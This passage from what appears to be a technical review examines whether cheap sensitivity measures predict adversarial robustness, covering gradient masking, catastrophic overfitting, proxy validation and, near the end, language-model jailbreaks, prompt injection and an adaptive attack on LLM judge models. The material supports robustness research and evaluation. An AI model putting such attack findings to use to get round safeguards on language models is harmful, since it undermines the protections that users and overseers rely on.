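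Gaussian noise has no such limit. At σ = 0.3, it raises about 16% of the black pixels above 0.3, or around 100 pixels in a typical digit, and all of them can activate the filters. The boundary is far from flat, because it lies outside the region where every pixel changes by less than 0.3, but errors are common just beyond that region. An evaluator who used the half-space formula to compare the two models would wrongly conclude that adversarial training had made this one more vulnerable to small changes per pixel.

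The noise result is much less misleading for Euclidean attacks. The network in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* was only 11.3% accurate under attacks with a Euclidean budget of 2, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network. A Euclidean attack can concentrate its whole budget on a few pixels and push them past the threshold. The training gave almost no protection against this, as the poor result in noise would suggest.

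Gradient attacks missed this weakness because the filters' derivatives are zero below the threshold, which leaves PGD no gradient to follow toward the larger pixel changes that would activate them. The network seemed accurate under Euclidean PGD, but attacks that use only the predicted class succeeded against it. The thresholds therefore make the network look more vulnerable to small per-pixel changes than it is when tested with noise, and more robust to Euclidean attacks than it is when tested with gradients.

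Ford and colleagues describe MNIST as a special case because thresholding works well on images that are nearly all black and white. Photographs have many intermediate values, so a network can't filter out small changes to them as easily.

### Strong curvature

A gradient can be correct at the input and still give a poor prediction farther away. Suppose the margin at a distance t along some direction is

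g(t) = 2 − t − 45t².

The slope at the input is −1, so the linear estimate puts the boundary at a distance of 2.0. The margin actually reaches zero at 0.2, because 0.2 + 45 × 0.04 = 2. At the edge of a perturbation budget of 0.5, the linear estimate of the margin is 1.5, but the true value is −9.75.

An evaluator who can bound the curvature can correct for it. Weng and colleagues prove that no perturbation shorter than

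(−b + √(b² + 2ag)) / a

can change the answer to a given rival class, where g is the margin, b is the gradient norm at the input, and a is the greatest curvature nearby. In the example, g = 2, b = 1 and a = 90, which gives exactly 0.2. For a real network, they estimate a by sampling, as CLEVER estimates the slope, so the result is again not a guarantee.

The method also requires smooth units. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces that meet at kinks, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere. Random samples of the curvature would miss the kinks, just as samples of the slope miss the jumps in Goodfellow's staircase.

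Curvature can also defeat an attack that takes one large step. Suppose the margin is instead

g(t) = 2 − 20t + 40t².

The model makes errors between t = 0.14 and t = 0.36. A one-step attack with a budget of 0.5 jumps over that range and lands where the margin is back at its starting value of 2.0. An attack that moves in steps of 0.05 finds an error on its third step. *SORA* (2026) reports that real networks can behave similarly, with accuracy rising and falling as the length of an FGSM step increases. It therefore adjusts the step size to the local curvature.

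The problem can appear suddenly when developers use one-step attacks for adversarial training to save computation. In catastrophic overfitting, the model still resists the one-step attack but loses nearly all its resistance to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a case on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the training data, while the model still resisted FGSM, a one-step attack.

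In a repeat run, Pan saved the model every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the one-step and ten-step attack directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the one-step attack no longer approximated the direction that PGD found.

Adding a few steps to the attack doesn't solve the problem. While the model's accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed, its accuracy under a three-step version with small steps rose to 86%. An evaluator who used either FGSM or the three-step attack to check a sensitivity measure would draw the wrong conclusion.

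Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse. Pan attributes it to the weights drifting in directions that hardly affect the training loss. Along the path from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% or more. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the network overfits to the training perturbations as if they were a backdoor trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) links the onset to gradients concentrating in a few coordinates. In its control experiment with FGSM, one of three training runs collapsed, so one run without a collapse is weak evidence that the training setup is stable.

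The angle between the attacks can give an early warning. In Pan's runs, its cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD collapsed. Checks once per epoch missed this decline. Pan prevents the collapse by resetting the weights to their running average when accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 8 percentage points on held-out images. This test can miss a collapse, since one model stayed accurate under PGD on the held-out images after losing its robustness on the test set.

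### Symptoms and checks

Several of the symptoms below come from Athalye and colleagues, who warn that their list may not cover every case of masking.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the loss are zero or tiny | Saturated probabilities or rounding | Differentiate the margin; measure output changes under small finite noise |
| An attack without gradients, or one copied from another model, beats PGD | Gradient masking | Use BPDA for any step without a useful derivative; run the Square Attack |
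| Gradients differ between runs on the same image | Randomness in the model | Average the gradient over several runs |
| A larger budget doesn't help the attack, or an unlimited budget leaves some images correct | A defective attack, often because of masking | Change the loss and step size; add steps and random starts |
| The attack works as well with random noise as with the gradient | An uninformative gradient | Compare predicted and measured slopes along the gradient |
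| A defence resists attacks but doesn't reduce errors in noise | Gradient masking, or thresholding as on MNIST | Run attacks without gradients, in more than one norm |
| A CLEVER score exceeds the distance of a successful attack | Samples that missed the steepest slopes | Use the attack's distance as the upper limit on r |
| The model resists one-step attacks but not PGD with many steps | Strong curvature or catastrophic overfitting | Compare the directions of the two attacks; run AutoAttack on test images |
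| A one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD | PGD stuck at a local optimum | Restart PGD from random points; vary the step size |
| Error rates at two noise scales imply different distances | A boundary that isn't flat | Don't convert the error rate into a distance; attack the model directly |

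## Testing the measures against real attacks

A sensitivity measure can pass every check for false readings and still predict vulnerability to attacks poorly. To test how well it predicts, an evaluator applies both the measure and strong attacks to the same models or inputs and compares the results. Few published tests do this well, and some of the highest reported correlations don't involve attacks.

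### A validation procedure

1. Decide whether the measure is supposed to rank models, rank inputs or predict distances, and fix the norm and the attack budget.
2. Collect models with different architectures and training methods. Include some trained on noise and at least one defence that masks its gradients, since these are likely to mislead a measure.
3. Attack each model with AutoAttack and with an attack adapted to that model, and keep the lower accuracy. To test a ranking of inputs or a predicted distance, use attacks that minimise the perturbation, and keep the shortest successful one for each input.
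4. Choose the measure's settings, such as the noise scale, on other models, and then leave them alone.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the measure and the attack results, with a 95% interval.
6. Repeat the calculation within each training method.

At an attack budget of 8/255, nearly every ordinary model has a robust accuracy of zero, so this measure can't rank them. A smaller budget or the median adversarial distance can distinguish them.

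Papers report agreement between two rankings in several ways. Spearman's correlation is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Pairwise agreement is the share in the same order. Without ties, a tau of 0.33 means that the rankings agree on about 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

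The confidence interval matters because most tests use few models. A Spearman correlation of 0.6 has an interval of about 0.2 to 0.8 with 20 models, and 0.5 to 0.7 with 200. The evaluator should calculate the interval by resampling models. Resampling only the images shows how precisely the test measured these particular models, but little about how well the measure would work on others. Several models from one family also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

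Rank correlation can't validate a predicted distance, so the evaluator should report the ratio of predicted to attacked distance and how often the prediction is too high. Ford and colleagues came closest to such a test when they compared noise tolerance with PGD distances, although they used medians over groups of 50 images. The other studies in this section test rankings.

### How mixing training methods inflates a correlation

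The numbers in this table are invented. A higher proxy score is supposed to mean a more robust model.

| Model (invented) | Training | Proxy score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 10 | 2% |
| B | Ordinary | 12 | 4% |
| C | Ordinary | 14 | 1% |
| D | Ordinary | 16 | 3% |
| E | Adversarial | 50 | 50% |
| F | Adversarial | 52 | 44% |
| G | Adversarial | 54 | 53% |
| H | Adversarial | 56 | 47% |

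Spearman's correlation is 0.76 over all eight models but exactly zero within each group of four. The proxy only distinguishes models that had adversarial training from those that didn't, which the evaluator could have learned by asking the developers. It doesn't help a developer choose between two adversarially trained models, which is the choice they are more likely to face.

A value close to 0.76 is expected from any measure that perfectly separates two large groups of equal size but ranks at random within them. Such a measure has a Spearman's correlation of 0.75 and a pairwise agreement of 75%. A new measure's pooled correlation should exceed 0.75 before anyone takes it as evidence that the measure does more than separate the groups.

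Real models can behave this way too. *PRBench*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers 229 models, 7 datasets, 10 architectures and 13 training methods. The table below shows its results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in ten ways. For images the model classifies correctly, the noise column gives the average probability that it still does so after every coordinate changes by a random amount of up to 0.1.

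| Training method | Clean accuracy | Stays correct under noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 61.7% | 0.0% |
| CVaR (worst random draws) | 89.9% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| ALP | 74.0% | 95.2% | 48.4% |
| MART | 82.3% | 95.9% | 46.9% |
| CLP | 81.5% | 96.3% | 49.1% |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 96.3% | 49.0% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 96.5% | 44.8% |
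| PGD | 83.8% | 96.6% | 46.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 97.0% | 44.0% |

The last seven methods all train on adversarial examples. Over all ten models, the Pearson correlation between the noise column and the AutoAttack column is 0.89, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.41. Among the seven adversarially trained models, the Spearman correlation is −0.68, so the models that did better in noise tended to do worse under attack. This correlation becomes −0.86 if the attack column also counts only images that the model first classified correctly.

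Seven models with one training run each can't establish a negative relationship, and the 95% interval for the correlation of −0.68 runs from about −0.95 to 0.15. But the results don't support ranking adversarially trained models by their accuracy in noise. Clean accuracy may explain the pattern. Methods that lost more clean accuracy, such as ALP, resisted attacks on a larger share of the images they still got right, and did slightly worse in noise.

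The same split between training methods appears across the whole benchmark. Training on random perturbations left robust accuracy near zero on every dataset. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate training methods for random noise may have little practical use, since adversarial training also improves accuracy in noise. Noise is limited as a proxy for attacks because models that resist attacks usually do well in noise, but so may models with no resistance at all.

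*PRBench* tests the ranking of models, and AutoAttack is a strong enough reference for standard networks like these. Weaker attacks would have changed the result. CVaR training draws several random perturbations of each image and trains on the ones with the highest loss. The resulting model was 42% accurate under 10-step PGD, 33% under 20-step PGD, and 0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), another gradient attack. This gap suggests that the training partly masked the gradients that PGD follows. An evaluator using 20-step PGD as the reference would have concluded that training on random perturbations gives substantial protection.

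### Correlations reported for gradient-based measures

The Fisher measure uses gradients to find how strongly a perturbation can change a model's probabilities. In their paper on Fisher information, Zhang and colleagues correlated it with an estimate of the Lipschitz constant, not with the results of attacks. Their correlations, between 0.80 and 0.95 for four architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10, are the highest reported for the measure. But the Lipschitz estimate was calculated from the gradient at each image, and the Fisher measure also uses gradients at that image, so a high correlation would be expected even if neither quantity predicted attacks.

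Zhang and colleagues compared their measures with attacks on four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. The order by average Fisher eigenvalue agreed with the order by PGD's success rate for four of the six pairs of models, and with the order by CW's for five. A random order would agree for three pairs on average. The average reciprocal of the eigenvalue matched CW's order exactly, and they conclude that it can replace CW to some extent. But a random order of four models has a 1 in 24 chance of a perfect match, and comparing two measures with two attacks makes it more likely that at least one would match by chance.

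The attacks were also too weak to be conclusive. Both ran for 20 steps on samples of 500 images, and the tests did not include AutoAttack. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples from CW. The average eigenvalue was 66% lower than in an ordinary ResNet-18, and CW's success rate fell by a similar proportion, from 94% to 30%. PGD's success rate fell only from about 99% to 87%. The measure therefore greatly overstated the improvement against PGD, which the model had not trained against.

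#### A proxy computed before training

Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, try to rank architectures before anyone trains them. Adversarial training of hundreds of candidates is very expensive, so even a rough ranking could save a lot of computation. Their score uses only the network's random initial weights and combines two quantities:

- How much the loss gradient changes when the input moves along the gradient's sign. This is a rough measure of curvature.
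- The average of the neural tangent kernel, which compares the output's gradients with respect to the weights at different images and helps predict how the network will learn.

Feng and colleagues tested the score on 223 networks that they had adversarially trained by the same method, which avoids the inflation described above. Kendall's tau between the score and robust accuracy was 0.33, with an interval of very roughly 0.24 to 0.42. The score therefore ranked about two thirds of pairs of networks correctly, which is useful for discarding poor candidates but not for choosing among good ones.

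Most of this predictive power may come from the kernel term, which describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights, and little from sensitivity to the input. An older proxy called MGM, essentially the kernel average alone, had a tau of −0.29. Reversing its ranking gives 0.29, nearly as high as the full score's tau. Six other existing proxies had values between −0.14 and 0.23.

Feng and colleagues also tested the score on a public set of 6,466 architectures with ordinary training. Against very weak attacks, with a budget of 0.1/255, tau was 0.38. As the budget grew, tau rose to 0.47 for FGSM but fell for PGD and vanished for APGD (a stronger version of PGD) and the Square Attack. They attribute the declines to strong attacks reducing almost every ordinary network to zero accuracy, which leaves no ranking to predict. If so, the FGSM figure also deserves little weight, because the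 ranking under FGSM then mostly reflects which networks resist a single step.

Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random architectures and adversarially trained the one with the best score. It was 50.0% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 48.6% for the best architecture from searches that used more computation. Because they trained only the top scorer, this is weak evidence that the score ranks architectures correctly. Networks without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers, also tended to score better. Feng and colleagues think this is probably a mistake, since such networks can be hard to train and the score doesn't account for training.

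#### Where the gradient falls on the image

Loss gradients tend to follow the edges of objects in robust classifiers and look more like noise in vulnerable ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, use this difference in a score called structural gradient alignment. They compute the loss gradient at an image, reduce it to a map of positive and negative signs, smooth the map, and find its edges. The score is the overlap between those edges and the edges in the image itself, averaged over ten images. The length of the gradient hardly matters, so the measure doesn't depend on the scale of the model's output scores.

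The images can come from outside the model's task. The main tests used photographs of faces and places, with the model's own answer as the label. The table shows pairwise agreement with the results of a 50-step PGD attack, averaged over the two kinds of photograph.

| Group of models | Number | Structural alignment | CLEVER | Margin ÷ gradient norm | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, Euclidean attacks | 13 | 96% | 88% | 88% | 53% |
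| Image classifiers, per-pixel attacks | 14 | 87% | 82% | 76% | 41% |
| Vision-language classifiers | 7 | 78% | 73% | 75% | 42% |
| Models that answer questions about images | 5 | 73% | 43% | 59% | 56% |

Almost all of these models had some form of adversarial training, so separating defended models from undefended ones doesn't fully explain the results. But the first row has a subtler version of this problem. Twelve of its 13 models are ResNets trained against Euclidean attacks, three at each of four budgets, and the other is an ordinary ResNet. Every model trained at a larger budget was more robust than every model trained at a smaller one. Ranking the models by training budget alone would get 66 of the 78 pairs right, and guessing the other 12 would bring the expected agreement to 92%. Structural alignment scores a few points higher than that, and CLEVER scores lower.

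The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other measures. Accuracy under FGSM on ten images can take only 11 values, so many models tie, and Wang and colleagues count each tie as a disagreement. They ran CLEVER with 500 gradients per image instead of the original 512,000. A margin is also harder to interpret on a photograph of a face when the model has no face class. CLEVER and the margin-based estimate both need a fixed list of classes. A model that writes free-form answers has no such list, so their scores in the last row depend on an improvised substitute for the margin.

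The attacks were strong enough to rank the 14 classifiers tested with per-pixel attacks. Wang and colleagues also had AutoAttack results for these models, and AutoAttack and PGD disagreed on the order of only 3 of the 91 pairs. Structural alignment agreed slightly better with AutoAttack than with PGD. The other groups were tested only with PGD from one starting point. The ranking of the last group is the least certain, because its four best models all kept between 85% and 91% of their correct answers under attack, and neighbours among them differed by only 11 to 15 questions out of 686.

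Structural alignment also shows why an evaluator should choose a measure's settings using models other than the ones being tested. Its settings for smoothing, edge detection and comparison can be combined in 4,608 ways. When Wang and colleagues picked the best combination after looking at the attack results, agreement rose from 84% to 98%. With five models, though, a random ranking has a 1 in 120 chance of being exactly right, so 4,608 random rankings would include about 38 perfect ones. The results in the table avoid this problem because the rule for choosing settings used only the spread of the scores.

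Wang and colleagues shuffled each gradient's values among the pixels to check whether their position matters. Average agreement fell from 84% to 62%. For the two groups of image classifiers it stayed between 69% and 89%, so the score's predictive power does not come only from the position of the values. For the other two groups it ranged from 34% to 56%, which is no better than guessing on average. The score is fast enough to compute for screening a large collection of models. Scoring the 14 classifiers on ten photographs took 18 seconds on one graphics card, whereas AutoAttack took 5.4 hours to test a single large model on 1,000 photographs.

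### Training a model to have smaller gradients

Adversarial training could produce a correlation between gradient size and vulnerability by changing both. Researchers can test this by reducing the gradients directly and then attacking the model.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a Swin Transformer image classifier only on clean ImageNet photographs, penalizing the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient with respect to each image. Its accuracy under AutoAttack came close to that of an adversarially trained model of the same design.

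| | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gap widens with the budget, as expected if the gradient at the clean image predicts the loss less accurately farther away. The penalty needs five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training with three-step PGD. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the result. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew, which wouldn't necessarily happen if the attack were defective.

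Earlier attempts to use such penalties on large datasets had done much worse. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. They took a trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLU activations with a smooth alternative, either GeLU or SiLU, and briefly fine-tuned each version. They then trained each version with either the penalty or adversarial examples.

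| Activation | Gradient penalty: clean | Gradient penalty: AutoAttack | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth units make so much difference because the penalty is a derivative, and to reduce it the optimiser has to differentiate again, with respect to the weights. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero. If a unit's input is just below zero at a training photograph, the unit contributes nothing to the gradient there, so the gradient doesn't reflect that a tiny change to the photograph would switch the unit on. The slope of a GeLU unit changes gradually, so the gradient at the photograph already reflects part of what happens nearby.

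The ReLU network's failure is better evidence of a problem with training than of a problem with gradients as a proxy. Its clean accuracy fell to 17%, so the optimiser had failed to find a good classifier of any kind. The experiment does not show whether a ReLU network with small gradients and good accuracy would resist attacks.

For models with smooth units, the results are good evidence that reducing gradients at clean images causes robustness, but the gradient norm is not a precise way to rank models. In one comparison over 1,000 images, the adversarially trained Swin model had a slightly larger average gradient than the best model trained with a gradient penalty, yet it was more robust (56% compared with 52% under AutoAttack at 4/255). Such mismatches are a general risk when training targets the measure itself, because the optimiser can keep lowering the measure without improving robustness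 as much.

The position of the gradient seems to matter as well as its size. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a model to align its gradients with the edges in the image, without directly penalizing their size. It was 35% accurate under AutoAttack at 4/255, well below the other two methods but far above the 0% of ordinary training. That fits the results for structural alignment, although the edge penalty may also have reduced the gradients indirectly.

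### Training a model on noise

The corresponding experiment for noise-based measures is to train on noisy images. If lowering the error rate in noise also moves the decision boundary away from clean images, this training should make attacks harder. Ford and colleagues report a moderate improvement in robustness to attacks on CIFAR-10, but Sutton and colleagues and *PRBench* report none. The experiments differ in both the noise and the attack.

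| Experiment | Training noise | Typical length of the noise | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | Gaussian, σ = 0.15 | 8.3 | PGD | Moderate improvement |
| Sutton and colleagues | Uniform, up to 0.1 per coordinate | 3.2 | Steps along one fixed gradient | Shorter successful attacks in all nine problems |
| *PRBench* | Uniform, up to about 0.03 per coordinate | 1.0 | AutoAttack | 0% accuracy with or without noise training |

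The half-space model suggests why the scale of the noise matters. Uniform noise of up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017. The *PRBench* model trained on this noise kept its correct answer in 99.1% of draws, which would require a flat boundary to be only 0.04 away from the image. An attack that changes every coordinate by 8/255 has a length of 1.74. Training could therefore make the model almost perfectly robust to the noise without moving the boundary far enough to stop the attack.

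An error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.15 would require a decision boundary about 0.35 away, which would help against small Euclidean attacks, but Ford and colleagues' network misclassified 22.5% of noisy test images. To withstand a change of 8/255 in every coordinate, a linear model with equal weights would need an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.75, and noise of that size would make most small photographs unrecognisable.

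Sutton and colleagues' result can't show whether the boundary moved, because noise training may have made their one-gradient attack more accurate. Repeating the experiment with AutoAttack, at several noise scales and with both small and large perturbation budgets, would settle most of the disagreement.

Noise training has had its clearest success on drawings of curves, where Kindermans and Staats had 66 million training images and a Euclidean attack budget of only 0.15. It seems to work when the network can learn to handle noise on new images as well as on its training images, and when the attack is small compared with the noise. Neither condition holds in the usual tests on photographs with a budget of 8/255.

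### Ranking the inputs to one model

The best evidence that a low-compute measure can rank inputs still comes from Ngnawé and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of up to 0.86 between margin and adversarial distance within adversarially trained models. Confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer, should do nearly as well in the same models. With two classes, confidence always increases with the margin, so the two rank inputs identically. With more classes, the rankings can differ, but only when a third class has a substantial probability or when rounding gives several confident predictions the same confidence value.

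Gradient size also differs between vulnerable and robust inputs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran 10-step PGD at 4/255 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient for photographs the model classified correctly under attack with the average for those it misclassified.

| Model | Right under attack | Average gradient norm, right | Average gradient norm, wrong |
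|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.25% | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 40.0% | 12 | 87 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 2.8% | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarially trained | 59.3% | 11 | 76 |

For the adversarially trained models, the gradients are about seven times larger on photographs the model got wrong. But this group includes photographs that the model misclassified before any attack, which make up 23 of the group's 41 percentage points for the Swin model. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that this model's gradients are especially large on such photographs, as expected, because the gradient of the cross-entropy grows when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Much of the sevenfold difference may therefore come from mistakes the model makes without any attack. A fair test of input ranking would leave out the photographs misclassified before the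 attack and report how much the gradient sizes of the two groups overlap.

The ordinary ResNet-50 illustrates a worse error, in which small gradients predicted where PGD would fail rather than which photographs were robust. About 25 of the 10,000 photographs survived PGD, and their average gradient was 0.03, compared with about 3,000 for the others. AutoAttack reduced the same model's accuracy to 0.00%, so the 25 were as vulnerable as the rest. The model's high confidence probably masked the gradients that PGD follows.

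Han and colleagues report that stability in noise identifies vulnerable images much better than confidence does, but they define vulnerability by that same stability and ran no attacks. They used their fast estimator to find the CIFAR-10 images whose classification was most and least stable in noise, then trained a small network to tell the two groups apart from the images. It was right 92% of the time. When they did the same for images with high and low confidence, it was right only 58% of the time.

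The experiment shows that stability in noise depends on visible features of the image. The least stable images tended to have muted colours and an object that blended into the background, while the most stable were bright, with strong contrast. The experiment doesn't show that confidence is worse than stability at predicting which images the original model will misclassify, since each small network only had to reproduce the score it was trained on. Testing whether noise ranks inputs by adversarial distance would require measuring both stability and distance for each image, using a minimising attack to find the distance.

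Han and colleagues also found large differences between classes. One CIFAR-10 model was much more stable on frogs than on aeroplanes. An evaluator who pools all the classes could therefore get a fairly good correlation from class differences alone, and should check the ranking within each class. Pooling training methods can cause the same problem when ranking models.

### How stable adversarial examples are in noise

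Noise can also help detect adversarial examples. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, so a little noise will often push the image back across it. The clean cat image, 1.20 from a flat boundary, practically never changes class under noise with σ = 0.1. If an attacker moves it 5% farther than necessary, it ends up 0.06 beyond the boundary, and the model classifies it as a cat again in 27% of draws of the same noise. An operator could flag inputs whose classification keeps changing under noise.

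An attacker who expects the check can easily avoid it. Using the full 8/255 on every coordinate moves the cat image 0.54 past the boundary, where fewer than one noise draw in ten million restores the right answer. The instability comes mainly from stopping close to the boundary. On a real network, an attack that goes well past the boundary could still be unstable because it lands in a small or narrow region of errors, but an attacker can search for a more stable example.

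The AT-PR method in *PRBench* does such a search during training. It runs PGD from several starting points, chooses the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it, and trains the model to classify that example correctly. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model did slightly better in noise than one trained on ordinary PGD examples (97.0% compared with 96.6%) and slightly worse under AutoAttack (44.0% compared with 46.3%). Each pass through the training data took 160 seconds instead of 30. The differences in scores are small and come from single runs, but they are in the direction one would expect if large regions of error cause most mistakes in noise while attacks can also exploit small ones.

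## Language models: sensitivity to rewording and resistance to attack

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Text can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, because the smallest edit replaces, inserts or deletes a whole character or token. That edit may leave the meaning unchanged or reverse it, for example by deleting "not" from an instruction. An evaluator therefore has to check, for each kind of edit, that the right answer stays the same.

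*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts harmless changes to a prompt into four kinds: word-level changes such as typos, padding with special characters, added context such as a persona, and paraphrases. It tests eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks and records how much accuracy each model loses to the worst variant of each kind. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to word-level changes and 1.9 to padding. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 0.8, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.4 and 21.6. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between these two losses is only about 0.29, so a model that loses little accuracy to word-level changes may still lose a lot to padding.

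Low sensitivity can also be a bad sign, because the model may be ignoring the question. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) revisited tests in which models keep much of their accuracy on text with all the nouns removed or the words shuffled. They conclude that this robustness comes from shortcuts in the benchmarks, such as function words that give away the answer.

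### Measuring a change in the output

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Narek Maloyan's PhD thesis of October 2026, defines sensitivity through the model's probabilities. Take a prompt x, a reworded prompt x′, and the model's own response to x, which has T tokens. At each position t, give the model the same earlier part of that response and compare its next-token probabilities under the two prompts:

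D(x, x′) = (1/T) · Σₜ JS(pₜ(x), pₜ(x′)).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

In this invented example, the response is a single token, "yes" or "no".

| Version of the prompt | Probability of "yes" | Divergence from the original | Answer |
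|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | | Yes |
| Extra space | 90% | 0 | Yes |
| Typo | 60% | 0.091 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 0.214 | No |

The average divergence over the three rewordings is 0.10 and the largest is 0.21. Maloyan's robustness score for a single prompt is 1 minus the largest divergence among all prompts within ε edits of it, and the overall score is the average over prompts. If these three rewordings were the only ones allowed, this prompt's score would be 0.79.

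A long response can hide an important change in a model's behaviour. Suppose the model refuses a harmful request in 200 tokens, and a rewording makes it comply. The original and reworded prompts may give different probabilities only for the first token, because the measure then supplies the rest of the refusal for both prompts. In that case, the divergence is at most 1/200, or 0.005.

### What the thesis proves and measures

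Maloyan defines local sensitivity as how much the output distribution changes in response to small input changes. For text, it is measured by the largest divergence that the smallest allowed edit can cause, which is analogous to a slope. If the divergence never exceeds L per edit, the robustness score is at least 1 − Lε, where ε is the number of edits allowed. With L = 0.05 and two edits, the score is at least 0.90. A high score also limits how many prompts can be very sensitive. At a score of 0.99, at most 10% of prompts can have a worst-case divergence above 0.1. Both results follow almost directly from the definition, as Maloyan acknowledges for the lower bound.

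A separate theorem limits how often attacks can succeed. Suppose that on 80% of prompts, no change within ε edits alters the model's answer, and that the model never gives an undesirable answer to an original prompt. Attacks within the same edit limit can then succeed on at most 20% of prompts. But the 80% must be measured using the worst edit for each prompt. An evaluator who tries only five random rewordings will usually overestimate it, and may then set the limit on attack success too low. Maloyan also proves that the worst edit changes the answer at least as often as a random one, but this result puts no upper limit on the damage an attacker can do.

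The theorem doesn't cover most attacks on language models. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content it should refuse, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material the model is processing. Both usually change far more than a few tokens. For these attacks, Maloyan proposes, as a hypothesis, a fitted curve relating attack success to sensitivity, and leaves measuring the correlation between the robustness score and attack results to future work.

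The experiments don't show that correlation either. Maloyan made five harmless edits to each of 20 prompts for GPT-4o-mini. The average robustness score was 0.115, and only 5% of the edits left the response exactly the same. These figures probably exaggerate the instability, because the model wrote each response freely instead of following one reference response. One extra word could therefore misalign all the later tokens even if the meaning stayed the same.

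The deliberate attack was an adaptive search that used about 1,000 model calls per attempt. It targeted five other models, which were judging other systems' answers, and succeeded in 43% to 74% of attempts. Since Maloyan didn't measure those models' sensitivity to harmless edits, the results can't show whether the more sensitive models were easier to attack.

### Sensitivity and attacks on the same models

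No published study appears to have reported how sensitivity to harmless rewording correlates with the success of deliberate attacks across many language models. *Prompt Injection as an Emerging Threat* (2025) notes that robustness tests mostly change surface wording, whereas an injection changes what the model is told to do.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced tokens in 300 passages and tested six small models, four from the GPT-2 family and two from Qwen2.5. In one condition, a gradient-guided attack chose the replacements. In the other, they put random tokens in the same positions. They measured the loss, which is high when the model assigns the text a low probability. In all six models, the attack raised the loss more than random replacement did.

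They don't report a correlation across models, but one can be calculated from their averages. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the six models rank in the same order under random replacement as under the attack. With up to 30% replaced, the rank correlation is −0.37, which means little with six models. The agreement at 5% may only reflect how well each model predicts undamaged text, since neither measurement subtracts that baseline. A second measure, the change in the model's continuation, can't be used to rank the models, because random replacement at 5% gave 0.18 for all six. Random replacement also damages a passage instead of rewording it, and the attack was designed to raise the loss, not to produce a harmful answer.

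*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared random-token attacks with a gradient-guided search on text classifiers of many sizes. On four tasks, extra computation generally raised the success of both attacks more slowly against larger models. On two simpler tasks, the results differed between the attacks. In one of these, judging which of two words is longer, extra random attempts raised the attack's success faster against larger models, but model size made little difference to the gains from extra search.

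They also trained classifiers on random-token attacks, much as others have trained image classifiers on noise. The success rate of the gradient-guided search fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models, while larger models improved less.

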